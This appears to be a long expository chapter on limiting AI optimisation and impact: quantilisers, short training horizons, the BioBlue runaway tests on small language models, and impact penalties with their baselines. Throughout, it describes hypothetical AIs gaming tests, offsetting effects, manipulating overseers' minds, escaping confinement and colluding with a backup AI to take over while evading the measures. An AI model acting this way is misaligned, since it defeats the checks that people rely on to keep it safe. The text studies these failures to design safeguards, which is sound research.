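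A less demanding version limits the horizon during training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a certain time, so that it never reinforces early actions for their later results. It cites work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who combined short horizons with an overseer's approval of each step and prevented some forms of multi-step reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend). In one of their tasks, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewarded the first step for what happened in the second, the model could learn to write tests that were easy to pass. With a short horizon, the reward for the tests depends on whether the overseer approves of them when the model writes them. The method's safety therefore depends a good deal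 on whether the overseer can recognise a weak test.

### Limiting how hard a system searches

Arbital uses the term *mild optimisation* for a system that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops, because it isn't trying to perfect its score. Mild optimisation is different from low impact. A system could try so hard to reduce its impact that it searches through strange plans for tiny improvements, and such a search is likely to find any flaw in the impact measure.

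Arbital's *Minimality principle* extends the idea to how a system thinks. It recommends that the first sufficiently advanced AI carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing later AIs from destroying the world. The least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking, even if another plan involves fewer risky-looking physical actions. A designer might let the system search within one subject for most purposes and require permission before it looks for strategies across every subject. A system clearing a disk would then compare ways of moving files without considering how to persuade the staff to stop complaining.

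In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky sums up this approach to limitation as "don't run the search", rather than making sure that the search returns a safe answer. He says this is difficult because a general system probably won't have separate parts for thinking about cars and about planes, so its designers can't simply weaken one of them. He also thinks people who propose removing an AI's "drive" are usually imagining something other than a system that compares expected utilities.

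A system that searches hard will still choose a plan close to the best one if its objective is only slightly wrong about every available plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the system's score for each available plan differs from the score people would give it by at most ε. At worst, the system overrates the plan it chooses by ε and underrates the best plan by ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the error is never more than 5 points, even an unlimited search loses at most 10 points.

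The condition has to hold for every plan, including those nobody has checked. In the website repair example, a programmer who left out lost orders and checked only careful plans would have measured an error of zero.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't currently tell whether such errors are harmless. Training never satisfies an objective perfectly, and no formal objective captures everything its developers intend. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can tell whether they will become disastrous under strong optimisation. The paper concludes that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. Marklund and colleagues' result on weaker optimisation pressure also supports a limit.

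*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that weaker optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning, including the useful parts, and would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The size of the loss depends on the task. A mild search can find a good way to fill a cauldron almost as easily as an exhaustive search can, but it may never find a cure for a disease. A large loss of performance may also be more acceptable if the alternative is a serious accident.

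### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a precise rule for limiting how hard a system searches. Her *quantiliser*, an alternative to a maximiser, picks at random from the best fraction of a distribution of actions that people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximiser that pursues stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

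The designer supplies a trusted *base distribution* D, which gives each action a probability, along with an objective U and a fraction q. The quantiliser then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by U.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions whose probabilities under D add up to q.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

Suppose D describes how experienced technicians clear disks, and U is the number of gigabytes freed. With q = 0.01, the system picks a random clean-up from the 1% that free the most space. With q = 1, it imitates the technicians. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to clean-ups that technicians sometimes do.

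The remaining actions have a total probability of q under D, so the system divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. Rejected actions get a probability of 0. If Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing action a, it follows that

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, where a cost can't be negative. The quantiliser's expected cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Replacing Q(a) with its upper limit gives

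expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

If the technicians cause $2 of damage per job on average, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes at most $200 on average. The bound holds for any kind of damage, including kinds the designer didn't think to list under "harmlessly".

| Fraction q | Most that any probability can grow | Limit for an action that is one in a million under D |
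|---|---|---|
| 1 | no growth | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 times | no limit |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. An apple chosen at random is very likely to be safe, even if the person choosing can't tell which one is rotten, but picking the apple that scores highest on a flawed standard might mean picking the rotten one.

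In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits true performance into the part that the objective measures and a part that it leaves out. If the omitted part can only lower performance, and the technicians lose at most k points to it on average, the quantiliser's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. No other method has a better guarantee in this setting if the designer knows nothing more about the omitted part.

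If the omitted part can also *raise* performance without limit, the quantiliser loses its guarantee, and only plain imitation has one. The technicians' average might look harmless because large hidden losses from some actions cancel large hidden gains from others. Selecting the top 1% by gigabytes could keep the actions that cause the losses without those that offset them.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three games with deliberately misleading objectives. The first rewards a car in a valley for how far right it is, although its real task is to reach the finish line quickly. The second rewards a one-legged hopping robot for leaning forward, although its real task is to stay upright and move forward. The third uses a pinball score that players can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. He built the quantilisers by training networks to copy only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

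In all three games, the systems that maximised the objective scored well on it but badly on the real task, where the quantilisers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilisers did substantially better on the hopping robot with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse on the car and the pinball game. The theory covers only pinball, because the omitted part can raise performance in the other two games, so it did not guarantee the improvement on the hopping robot. These results modestly support quantilisers as a defence against misleading objectives, but provide little evidence that they do better than copying people.

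### Where the guarantee gives little protection

The bound is a multiple of the risk already in the base distribution. Suppose 1% of the technicians' clean-ups skip the backup. These are probably some of the fastest, so if the objective rewards speed, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 might choose only from them. The bound allows this, since 100 times 1% is 100%. Asking for speed could therefore undo the protection even when all the data come from competent people who occasionally skip a step.

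It is also unclear how to obtain a good base distribution. One could train a model to predict what a technician would do next, but a very accurate model might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantiliser almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the model's mistakes. Carey's method of copying the best demonstrations needs a lot of data, because the top 1% of his 3,835 hopping demonstrations is only about 38. One participant in a discussion published by the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

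The bound weakens quickly when a system quantilises at every step, because each step can multiply the probability of the whole sequence by up to 1/q. With q = 0.01, three steps can multiply it by a million, so a harmful sequence that was one in a million under D could become certain, even though each step might look normal on its own. Quantilising over complete plans instead applies the factor only once per job, but small risks still add up over many jobs, as they do under a fixed limit on risk per action.

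The bound applies equally to good and bad plans. If only one in a million of the technicians' plans would solve an unusual fault, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. Setting q to one in a million would let it pick the solution every time, but would also remove all protection against harmful plans that are equally rare. Quantilisers are therefore best suited to jobs that people already do fairly well, such as clearing a disk. Arbital raises the same concern about the long run, since very good futures may be very improbable under current conditions.

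Quantilisers are more stable than satisficers. Arbital notes that a quantiliser is less likely than a satisficer to turn itself into a maximiser or build one. Technicians clearing a disk hardly ever build powerful new AI systems, so that action has a tiny probability under D, and the bound keeps it small. The advantage would shrink if D came from the records of present-day agents, many of which routinely start sub-agents.

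Developers already use a related method to train language models. They reward good answers but subtract a penalty as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which limits the *average* change, whereas a quantiliser limits the change for each action separately. With q = 0.01, a quantiliser's divergence from the base distribution is about 6.6 bits, and it gives a one-in-a-million action a probability of at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence could give that action a probability of about 38%. The usual penalty can therefore keep a model close to its starting point on most answers and still allow a large increase in the probability of one rare, harmful answer. Carey makes a related criticism of methods that choose the action with the best weighted sum of reward and imitation, since some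 of these have no limit on their losses.

### Language models told to keep a quantity in range

None of these designs helps if the system stops following its limited goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested for this in two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did four simple management tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps per task.

In one task, the model must keep a quantity near a target. At each step the quantity changes by a random whole number from −5 to 3, so it falls by 1 on average, and the model decides how much to add. Each unit it adds earns 1 point. There is no penalty while the quantity stays within 10 of the target, but at 11 above the target the model loses 110 points per step. Adding more and more is therefore a bad strategy even if the only aim is to maximise points. The model sees the rules, its full history and a separate score for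 each part of the task.

A second task has two such quantities, which vary independently. In a third, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two growing stocks, and does best by keeping them balanced. In the last, the model harvests a resource that grows back, up to a maximum of 20 units.

Some runs went well throughout. In many others, the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then fell into a pattern of pushing a quantity far beyond its target, sometimes by larger amounts each time, or pursuing one goal and neglecting the other. They could add nothing when a single quantity was too high, but often seemed unable to do this when there were two. In the harvesting task, GPT-4o mini instead let the resource reach its maximum and then took too little, often repeating the same cycle of actions.

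Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisers. The behaviour looks similar, but the cause is probably different. Bostrom's superintelligence keeps counting paperclips because each recount slightly raises its expected score, whereas these models lost points by continuing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were copying their own earlier actions instead of responding to the results. If so, penalising extra effort would not be enough to stop them, because they were already ignoring much larger penalties.

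Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at long tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also found many of the patterns by reading individual run logs, which helps identify kinds of failure but makes it hard to estimate how common they are. Even so, the tasks were so simple that a few lines of ordinary code could have kept the quantity in range. The manager who asks for 400 gigabytes and no more could, as a precaution, have separate software stop the job once that space is free.

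## Low impact as a penalty: defining a small change to the world

Software that stops the clean-up at 400 gigabytes monitors only the disk. Before then, the system could still crash the accounts program or lock staff out of their email, and nobody can list every such effect in advance. The designer could instead add a penalty for any other change, so that the system looks for the least disruptive way to clear the disk.

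Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote this idea as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, and R is an *impact measure*, a formula for how much the system changes the world. The *penalty weight* μ sets how strongly measured impact counts against success. They hoped that with a good R, even a careless goal like "make paperclips" would lead a very powerful system to make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things alone.

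They give u an upper limit that the system can get close to without much difficulty, but R has no upper limit. If u had none either, a large enough success could outweigh any amount of impact.

### A world in which the system never started

Measuring a change requires a *baseline*, the state or course of events against which we compare the system's effects. For the website, this morning's state would be a poor baseline, because customers keep placing orders and a system judged against it would have a reason to stop them. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the future with one in which nobody ever successfully switched the system on.

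To make this comparison precise, they imagine that the signal that starts the system travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. Since either can happen, the system can estimate the probability of any future event given X and given ¬X, and R measures how far these estimates differ. The designers can still make X almost certain, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

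They would also put the system in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is on. Otherwise, their reactions to its mere existence would count as its impact. The box isn't meant to restrain the system, as BoMAI's sealed room is, because R is supposed to do that.

### Four ways to measure the difference

The two futures always differ completely at the level of particles. Armstrong and Levinstein want a penalty R that is unaffected by whether the US president's atoms are slightly further to the left, but very large if the system escapes and eliminates all humans.

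Their first measure describes the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values for all of these quantities belong to the same cell. The measure is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|.

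The designers don't have to measure these quantities or even define them well, because the system estimates them. "Closing prices" could just mean the signal on a certain wire. If the system destroyed the exchange, the wire would carry noise instead of prices, and R would register the change. The designers must leave out anything directly tied to X, such as the system's own electricity consumption. Naiff and Goel point out in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that the measure depends only on the state of the world, so the system would gain nothing by building a sub-agent to act for it.

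The formula can understate a large change when there are very many cells. Suppose that, with the system off, the future is equally likely to be in any of a million cells, and that switching it on spreads the probability evenly over a million other cells. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001 even though the two sets of possible futures share no cells. Adding up the changes over all cells gives 2, the highest possible total. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), the post in which several of these measures first appeared, suggested such a sum, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their maximum. But the maximum and the sum both have an upper limit, so a plan that has already reached it can do more damage without further penalty.

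A system that controlled the world could also set every variable to its expected value. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this, but say the measure is meant to stop the system before it gains that much control. Each added variable should make it harder for the system to gain power without disturbing at least one of them.

The second measure is based on how much it matters to know that the system was on. Given a large set of utility functions, each of which scores the world in its own way, the impact is the largest difference that X makes to the expected value of any of them, whatever else one knows. If one function counted only the fish in Lake Victoria, and the expected number were the same with or without X, the system would have no impact by that function. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI could choose a set that covers whatever people might care about.

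Armstrong's earlier post proposed a more ambitious version that compares how much different facts matter. Without a powerful AI, the name of the next US president is more important than the fact that some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If an AI plans to take over this year, the second fact becomes more important. A low-impact system should leave the relative importance of such facts unchanged. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013), he called this information-based approach the most promising of his ideas.

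The third measure is detectability. If nobody today could work out whether a particular nineteenth-century Londoner had existed, that person probably had very little impact. The system could imagine an ideal observer who examines the world in, say, 50 years and tries to tell whether X happened. Since an observer who saw everything might always succeed, Armstrong and Levinstein give the observer a random sample of the evidence and ask how large it must be before one hypothesis looks ten times as likely as the other. Their formula sets R equal to this sample size. But a system that transforms the world is detectable from a small sample, which makes R small, so a designer would have to reverse the measure to use it as a penalty.

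A reader of Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI no back channels* pointed out that a system whose impact is measured after 50 years could run amok for 49 and spend the last year putting everything back. The reader also suggested a second check at 60 years to catch subtle biases that the first had missed. Neither check would detect what happened to people in the meantime if no trace of it remained.

The last measure compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions. An unrestrained AI would probably force the world towards a narrow range of futures, so the distribution given X would have a much sharper peak than the one given ¬X. One could compare their means, variances and peaks without knowing what any of the futures contain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't work because it is infinite when one distribution rules out worlds that the other allows. Every world in which the AI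 is on is impossible given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein mention some bounded alternatives. They also concede that an AI might produce a distribution that has the right shape but contains only worlds that serve its goal, which seems a serious defect.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Even with a perfect R, someone has to choose μ. Consider a system with three options. An ordinary plan has u = 0.9 and R = 1, taking over the world has u = 1 and R = 1,000, and doing nothing scores 0. The ordinary plan beats the takeover when

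0.9 − μ > 1 − 1,000μ,

which means that μ must be above about 0.0001. It beats doing nothing when μ is below 0.9. The highest weight that works is about 9,000 times the lowest, so the designers have plenty of room for error.

The limit on u is essential. If taking over the world could earn u = 10,000, the ordinary plan would beat it only for μ above about 10. At those values the ordinary plan scores less than doing nothing, so no value of μ would make the system choose it.

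An accurate R is just as important. The table also includes a drastic plan that should have a huge penalty, but the system measures its impact as only 0.5.

| Plan | u | Measured R | Score at μ = 0.00001 | Score at μ = 0.1 | Score at μ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 0.9 | 1 | 0.89999 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Takeover | 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | −99 | −1,499 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
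| Drastic plan, mismeasured | 1 | 0.5 | 0.999995 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The drastic plan beats the ordinary one at every weight μ, because it has both a higher u and a lower measured R. Raising μ to between 0.9 and 2 as a precaution makes things worse, since the drastic plan is then the only one that beats doing nothing.

Designers who don't know the right weight could start with a very high μ, at which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system acts. A plan scores above zero once μ falls below u/R, so the system first carries out the plan with the most success per unit of measured impact. That is the ordinary plan if the measurements are right. But if the drastic, mismeasured plan is available, the system would carry it out first, as soon as μ dropped below 2.

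Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this procedure could fail even if no plan is mismeasured. The designers might take a million small steps during which the system does nothing, then jump over the safe range on the next. In the example, the safe range is wide because the takeover has a thousand times the impact of the ordinary plan. If a dangerous plan with u = 1 had an R of 1.2, the safe range would shrink to weights between 0.5 and 0.9. With an R of 1.1, there would be no safe range. Naiff and Goel add that the designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the system may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

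Because R has no limit, very unlikely impacts can dominate the expected penalty. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an impact of 10¹⁵ adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, so a system that took such chances seriously would spend all its effort on reducing them. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a proposed penalty that alarmed Yudkowsky because it was a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero in some imaginable worlds, making the penalty enormous. To avoid this problem, the penalty must not grow faster than the probability of incurring it shrinks.

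The system also calculates R using its own beliefs about the world. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a sloppy definition might let it lower the penalty by changing how it processes its inputs. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to do this would be stronger than with an ordinary reward, because a system that mistakenly believes its plans have low impact is still free to pursue its task in the real world. They found little research on this problem.

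### When every act changes everything

Arbital explains that impact can't usefully be defined as the number of things a system affects, because every act eventually affects everything. Even the twitch of a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms on the far side of the galaxy. If every plan has the same enormous penalty, subtracting it doesn't change how the plans rank, so the system behaves as if it had no penalty.

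This failure might appear only after deployment. During training, a system may have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, and it will seem to choose plans with few side effects. When it later learns enough physics to predict that every action affects everything, the penalty stops distinguishing between plans. By then the system may be too capable for anyone to shut down.

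One could instead add up how far each atom ends up from where it would have been if the system had taken the *null action*, defined as doing nothing. This measure would have to keep its meaning when the system replaces its theory of atoms with a theory of quarks. It would also give the system strange priorities. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI discovers that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human to correct the orbits would count as a trivial change compared with the displacement of so much mass.

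Weather creates a related problem, because tiny disturbances grow until they alter the position of nearly every air molecule. Any action a system takes would therefore move the molecules about as far as directing a hurricane at an obstacle would, so a penalty based on their positions would do little to discourage the hurricane.

Armstrong proposes comparing probabilities instead of outcomes. The system estimates the chance of a hurricane in Florida given that it is switched on (X) and given that it is not (¬X), then takes the difference. Switching the system on may well move some hurricane, but if the system cannot predict which one, the two estimates are nearly equal.

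Yudkowsky criticised this idea in the comments on the 2012 post. He imagined a user who asks an AI a mathematical question and sneezes on seeing the answer, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To cancel its impact, the AI breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that the sneeze wouldn't change the *probability* of a hurricane, because too many other unknown events influence the weather.

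A simple model supports Christiano. Suppose a hurricane occurs if an odd number of 1,001 small events happen. One of these events is the sneeze, and the AI is 99% sure whether each of the others will happen. Knowing about the sneeze then changes the AI's probability of a hurricane by 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. With a million such events, the effect would be far too small to matter.

But not every large effect is chaotic. Another commenter described an answer that proves a theorem which, as the AI can foresee, leads physicists to a new source of energy. In Yudkowsky's preferred example, the answer causes a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI then goes to extraordinary lengths to reunite them. Comparing probabilities removes the effects that a system can't predict, but a more capable system can predict more, so it would find more effects to cancel.

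Leaving out unpredictable effects also creates a loophole. Arbital asks whether a system could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. As with the gas leak, the added risk to each person could be too small to notice, although a measure of total deaths might detect the harm. In the 2019 discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna added that a system with no penalty for butterfly effects might cause them deliberately.

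### Offsetting and holding the world still

A plan's wanted consequences are also changes to the world, so an impact penalty counts them. If a disease kills 10 million people a year and a system cures it, annual deaths will be 10 million below the baseline. The system could return deaths to the baseline by killing 10 million people a year in some other way. This is *offsetting*, or cancelling a consequence of the task, even a wanted one, to reduce measured impact. In the office example, the system could make the server's disk still look full so that staff don't notice the free space and start saving larger files.

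Some offsetting is welcome. Naiff and Goel mention a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it before leaving. They suggest that a system might have a reason to undo its effects soon after causing them, but not to reverse old changes that people have come to rely on.

The designers might try to exempt all effects of completing the task from the penalty. In Arbital's example, a system is told to paint all cars pink, and people should be free to notice the new colour and talk about it. But if the system uses paint made of self-replicating machines, the spread of those machines is also an effect of painting the cars. We could say that people's surprise is acceptable and the spread isn't, but that requires the judgements about good and bad that the impact measure was supposed to avoid.

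Arbital considers a neutral way to decide which effects to allow: the system could allow only the typical consequences of completing its task. Nearly every way of painting a car pink makes people notice, but very few involve self-replicating machines, so the system could allow the first effect and not the second. This rule gives the wrong answer for a system that shuts down a nuclear plant, because people would want it to release as little radiation as possible, not a typical amount. A more modest solution would be to list the few large consequences that the requester wants, such as better health and a bigger population after a cure, and penalise everything else. The system could also show its operators every remaining large effect, in order of size, before it acts. This would be useful even without a neutral definition, though the impact measure would need to rank effects roughly as people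 would.

A system could also lower its measured impact by preventing the rest of the world from changing. Arbital describes a hypothetical system that edits its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything on its expected course. A third builds a weather-control system during its first job so that its later jobs won't disturb the weather.

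Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Armstrong's 2012 post, saying that a large penalty covering the whole world would lead an AI to use great power to minimise it. Christiano replied that u lies between 0 and 1 and the system can always do nothing, so it will never accept an expected penalty above 1. Launching vast numbers of tiny machines to stabilise the world would surely incur a larger penalty.

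Christiano's reply works if doing nothing has almost no penalty. But an idle system that is switched on still differs from one that never started. If its circuits and display gave it a penalty of 50 even while idle, a stabilising scheme that reduced this to 10 would gain 40 points, far more than the task could earn. Measuring impact from a null action would remove this penalty by definition. Yudkowsky objected that the system could then exploit whatever the designers had counted as doing nothing, such as the exact timing of its display.

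### Two systems that back each other up

Measuring impact against the null action can also make a large impact look like none. In a problem that Arbital credits to Armstrong, two AIs share a task, and if either fails to act, the other does all of it. Each can reason that the world would be much the same if it did nothing, so its own R is almost zero, even if the two take over the world together. A single AI could create the same problem by building its own backup. This changes very little during the first job, because the pair does only what one system would have done, but from the second job onwards each can have a large impact and a low R because the other would have acted in its place.

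Armstrong and Levinstein's wire has the same difficulty. They note that if the signal were blocked, people would probably try to switch the system on again. If the second attempt succeeded a day later, a system that intended to take over would do so whether or not the first signal had been blocked, and most of the future would look the same given X as given ¬X. They suggest ways to make the system ignore any second attempt. They also propose making several low-impact AIs disregard each other's existence, since many small impacts could add up to a large one. But they call this a patch, and warn that patching ends "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", rather than when the idea is safe.

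### Getting useful work from a low-impact system

A strict impact penalty can make a system useless. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news of what the AI had done might influence AI research, economic policy or philosophy. If the system could foresee this, it might have no plan that achieved anything while keeping R low. They therefore propose exceptions for effects that people want, which are easier to describe than all the unwanted ones.

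The penalty has an exception for the AI's message. A separate device produces random messages when the AI is off, so any given message could appear in either case. R compares futures in which the AI sent a particular message with futures in which the device happened to send the same one. The content of the message therefore does not count as impact, but hacking a bank or escaping from the box still does. This protects the manager from everything except the message itself, which could still be a harmful script, as with BoMAI.

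A second method exempts a result from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random device would have picked one if the AI had been off. If the stock outperforms the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. R compares the future in which the AI's advice succeeds with the future in which a random pick succeeds by luck. The AI can help the owners achieve a result that had one chance in 1,000 of happening anyway. It gains nothing by rigging the market, because that future wouldn't resemble one of ordinary good luck. The short list also gives a guarantee like a quantiliser's, since the recommendation can do at most 1,000 times as much expected harm as a random pick.

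The third method has two AIs each provide half of an answer. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. One AI, Alice, considers only futures in which the other, Bob, is off. In those futures nobody supplies the second coordinate and the laser misses, so Alice can give the correct first coordinate and still have a low impact. Bob reasons the same way about the second. Since both are almost certainly on, the laser hits the asteroid, but neither AI had a reason to hide anything dangerous in its coordinate.

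This works only if the two AIs can't find out about each other. Two robots walking around the same laser would each see that the other was active, but each would care only about futures in which the other wasn't. Armstrong and Levinstein say their behaviour would be undefined. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), doubted that the scheme was much use even for AIs that can't move. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could give the calculation to a system that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, the coordinate that counts as "correct" might achieve its effect in a way nobody intended.

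Some valuable work may not fit any of these exceptions. Alex Turner's *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Christiano asking what "low impact" would mean for an AI that helps people cope with a rapidly changing world by negotiating agreements or improving institutions. Christiano expects things to go wrong gradually, as people lose track of what is happening, and he doubts that such failures involve more impact than the intended behaviour. He thinks low impact would help mainly if people had decided not to transform the world with AI and wanted to avoid doing so by accident. Turner's own doubts include a competitive problem. If many people run powerful AIs kept safe only by an impact penalty, the first person to set the penalty too low could cause a disaster for everyone.

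### Whether low impact is simpler than low badness

The case for an impact penalty depends on low impact being easier to specify than harmlessness. Arbital describes the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. A list of bad effects would have no such core and would leave a gap whenever the system became able to affect something new. A general preference for fewer changes would cover those new things automatically.

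*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that no purely formal definition of low impact can work, including Armstrong's own attempts. He imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three switch on a green, red or blue light, and its makers can't remember whether the fourth switches on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Only the nuclear war seems like a large impact. But some possible utility function treats a yellow light in that room as the worst thing imaginable, and by that standard the war is the cautious choice. A measure that gave equal weight to every utility function wouldn't distinguish between the two, so someone has to decide which features of the world are important.

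Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this resembles theorems showing that no method works for every conceivable problem. Despite such theorems, people often solve the problems they face. A system that has learned to describe the world in useful terms probably won't treat a yellow light as a catastrophe, and Shah thinks informal reasoning about this could justify a good deal of confidence, though not certainty to one part in a billion. This seems right for a system trained on human language, which already divides the world up roughly as people do. Shah still doubts impact measures because he thinks it is hard for one to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and let the system do useful work all at once. He thinks researchers had mostly neglected the requirement that the system do useful work.

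Armstrong believes that defining low impact is still strictly easier than defining everything people value, because people who disagree about morality can agree that a robot should avoid breaking vases but may disturb the air in the room. Naiff and Goel give the example of Gandhi and Hitler, who would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, though not that it was wrong. They also note that an impact measure can rely on rough proxies. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but a plan that makes it disappear would almost certainly change something they do care about. Overestimating impact is also less harmful than underestimating it, because it only makes the system less useful.

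When people disagree about an act's impact, Naiff and Goel suggest counting it as high if anyone considers it high. That could easily make a system useless, since among billions of people someone will object strongly to almost anything. They also suggest training a separate model on people's ratings of impact, once the system has learned enough about the world to connect its actions with their results. They warn that the system might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

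Daniel Filan, in the 2019 discussion, suspected that any workable impact measure would have to describe the world almost exactly as people do when they judge how good it is. Teaching a system that description might take as much human input as teaching it values directly, which would make the measure unnecessary. Krakovna thought that a measure could draw on human values and still require much less input than describing them fully. In the same discussion, Wei Dai questioned whether preventing catastrophes is enough, because a system that relies on a measure that does only that still isn't safe to use for ordinary jobs.

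An impact measure designed to stop a takeover would not penalise an AI for deleting the manager's contract, for example, because the deletion has no noticeable effect on variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the Shanghai stock exchange. The designer could add every file on the server to the list of variables, but then deleting a duplicate file would count as much as deleting the contract.

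## Measuring side effects in reinforcement learning: baselines, reachability and attainable utility

If a system deletes a duplicate file, it can be restored from the original, but if the system deletes the only copy of a contract, the contract is lost. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers used this difference to design impact measures that a program can calculate, and tested them on small agents trained by reinforcement learning.

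At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It learns to increase its total reward, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

An impact penalty lowers the task reward by the penalty weight μ times the deviation from the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline and the measure of deviation as separate choices, because a poor choice of either can give the agent a bad incentive.

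### Four baselines for one vase

In one example, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone.

If the baseline is the *starting state*, in which the vase is intact, the agent has no reason to break the vase after saving it, so this baseline suits the task. But an agent whose task was to sweep the floor would also have a reason to take the vase off the belt, because a broken vase would differ from the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Interference may be welcome when it saves a vase, but in their sushi-restaurant version the belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, and the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

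An agent has no such incentive if the baseline is a world in which it *never acted*, since the vase or the sushi would have reached the end of the belt without it. But this baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to save the vase. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every further step with an intact vase adds to the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. Leaving the vase safe earns 50 − 15 = 35 points, but putting it back on the belt, where it breaks 3 steps later, earns 50 − 3 = 47, so the agent has an incentive for offsetting, as with the cured disease.

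The *stepwise* baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing *at this step*. With this baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for saving the vase only once, when it earns the reward. From then on, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it breaks later, the agent incurs no penalty, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

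Naiff and Goel describe a *future inaction* baseline, which compares outcomes over a longer period. The agent predicts what will happen if it takes an action and then does nothing, and what will happen if it does nothing from now on. If the action is putting a vase on the belt, the vase breaks only in the first prediction, so the agent is penalised for the action that causes the damage. The agent has to predict far enough ahead for this to work. If the vase takes ten steps to reach the end of the belt and the agent predicts only five, the vase is intact in both predictions.

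| Baseline | Agent that must save the vase | Agent with another task | Effects it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | saves it and leaves it safe | takes it off the belt (interference) | none in this example |
| Never having acted | saves it, then puts it back (offsetting) | leaves it alone | none in this example |
| Not acting at this step | saves it and leaves it safe | leaves it alone | delayed effects |
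| Not acting from now on | saves it and leaves it safe | leaves it alone | effects after the predicted period |

### Counting lost options

A simple measure of deviation is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. If every action has a certain result, the *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x → y) = γ^N,

where N is the number of steps on the fastest route. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if there is no route. The *unreachability* penalty is then 1 − R(current state → baseline state).

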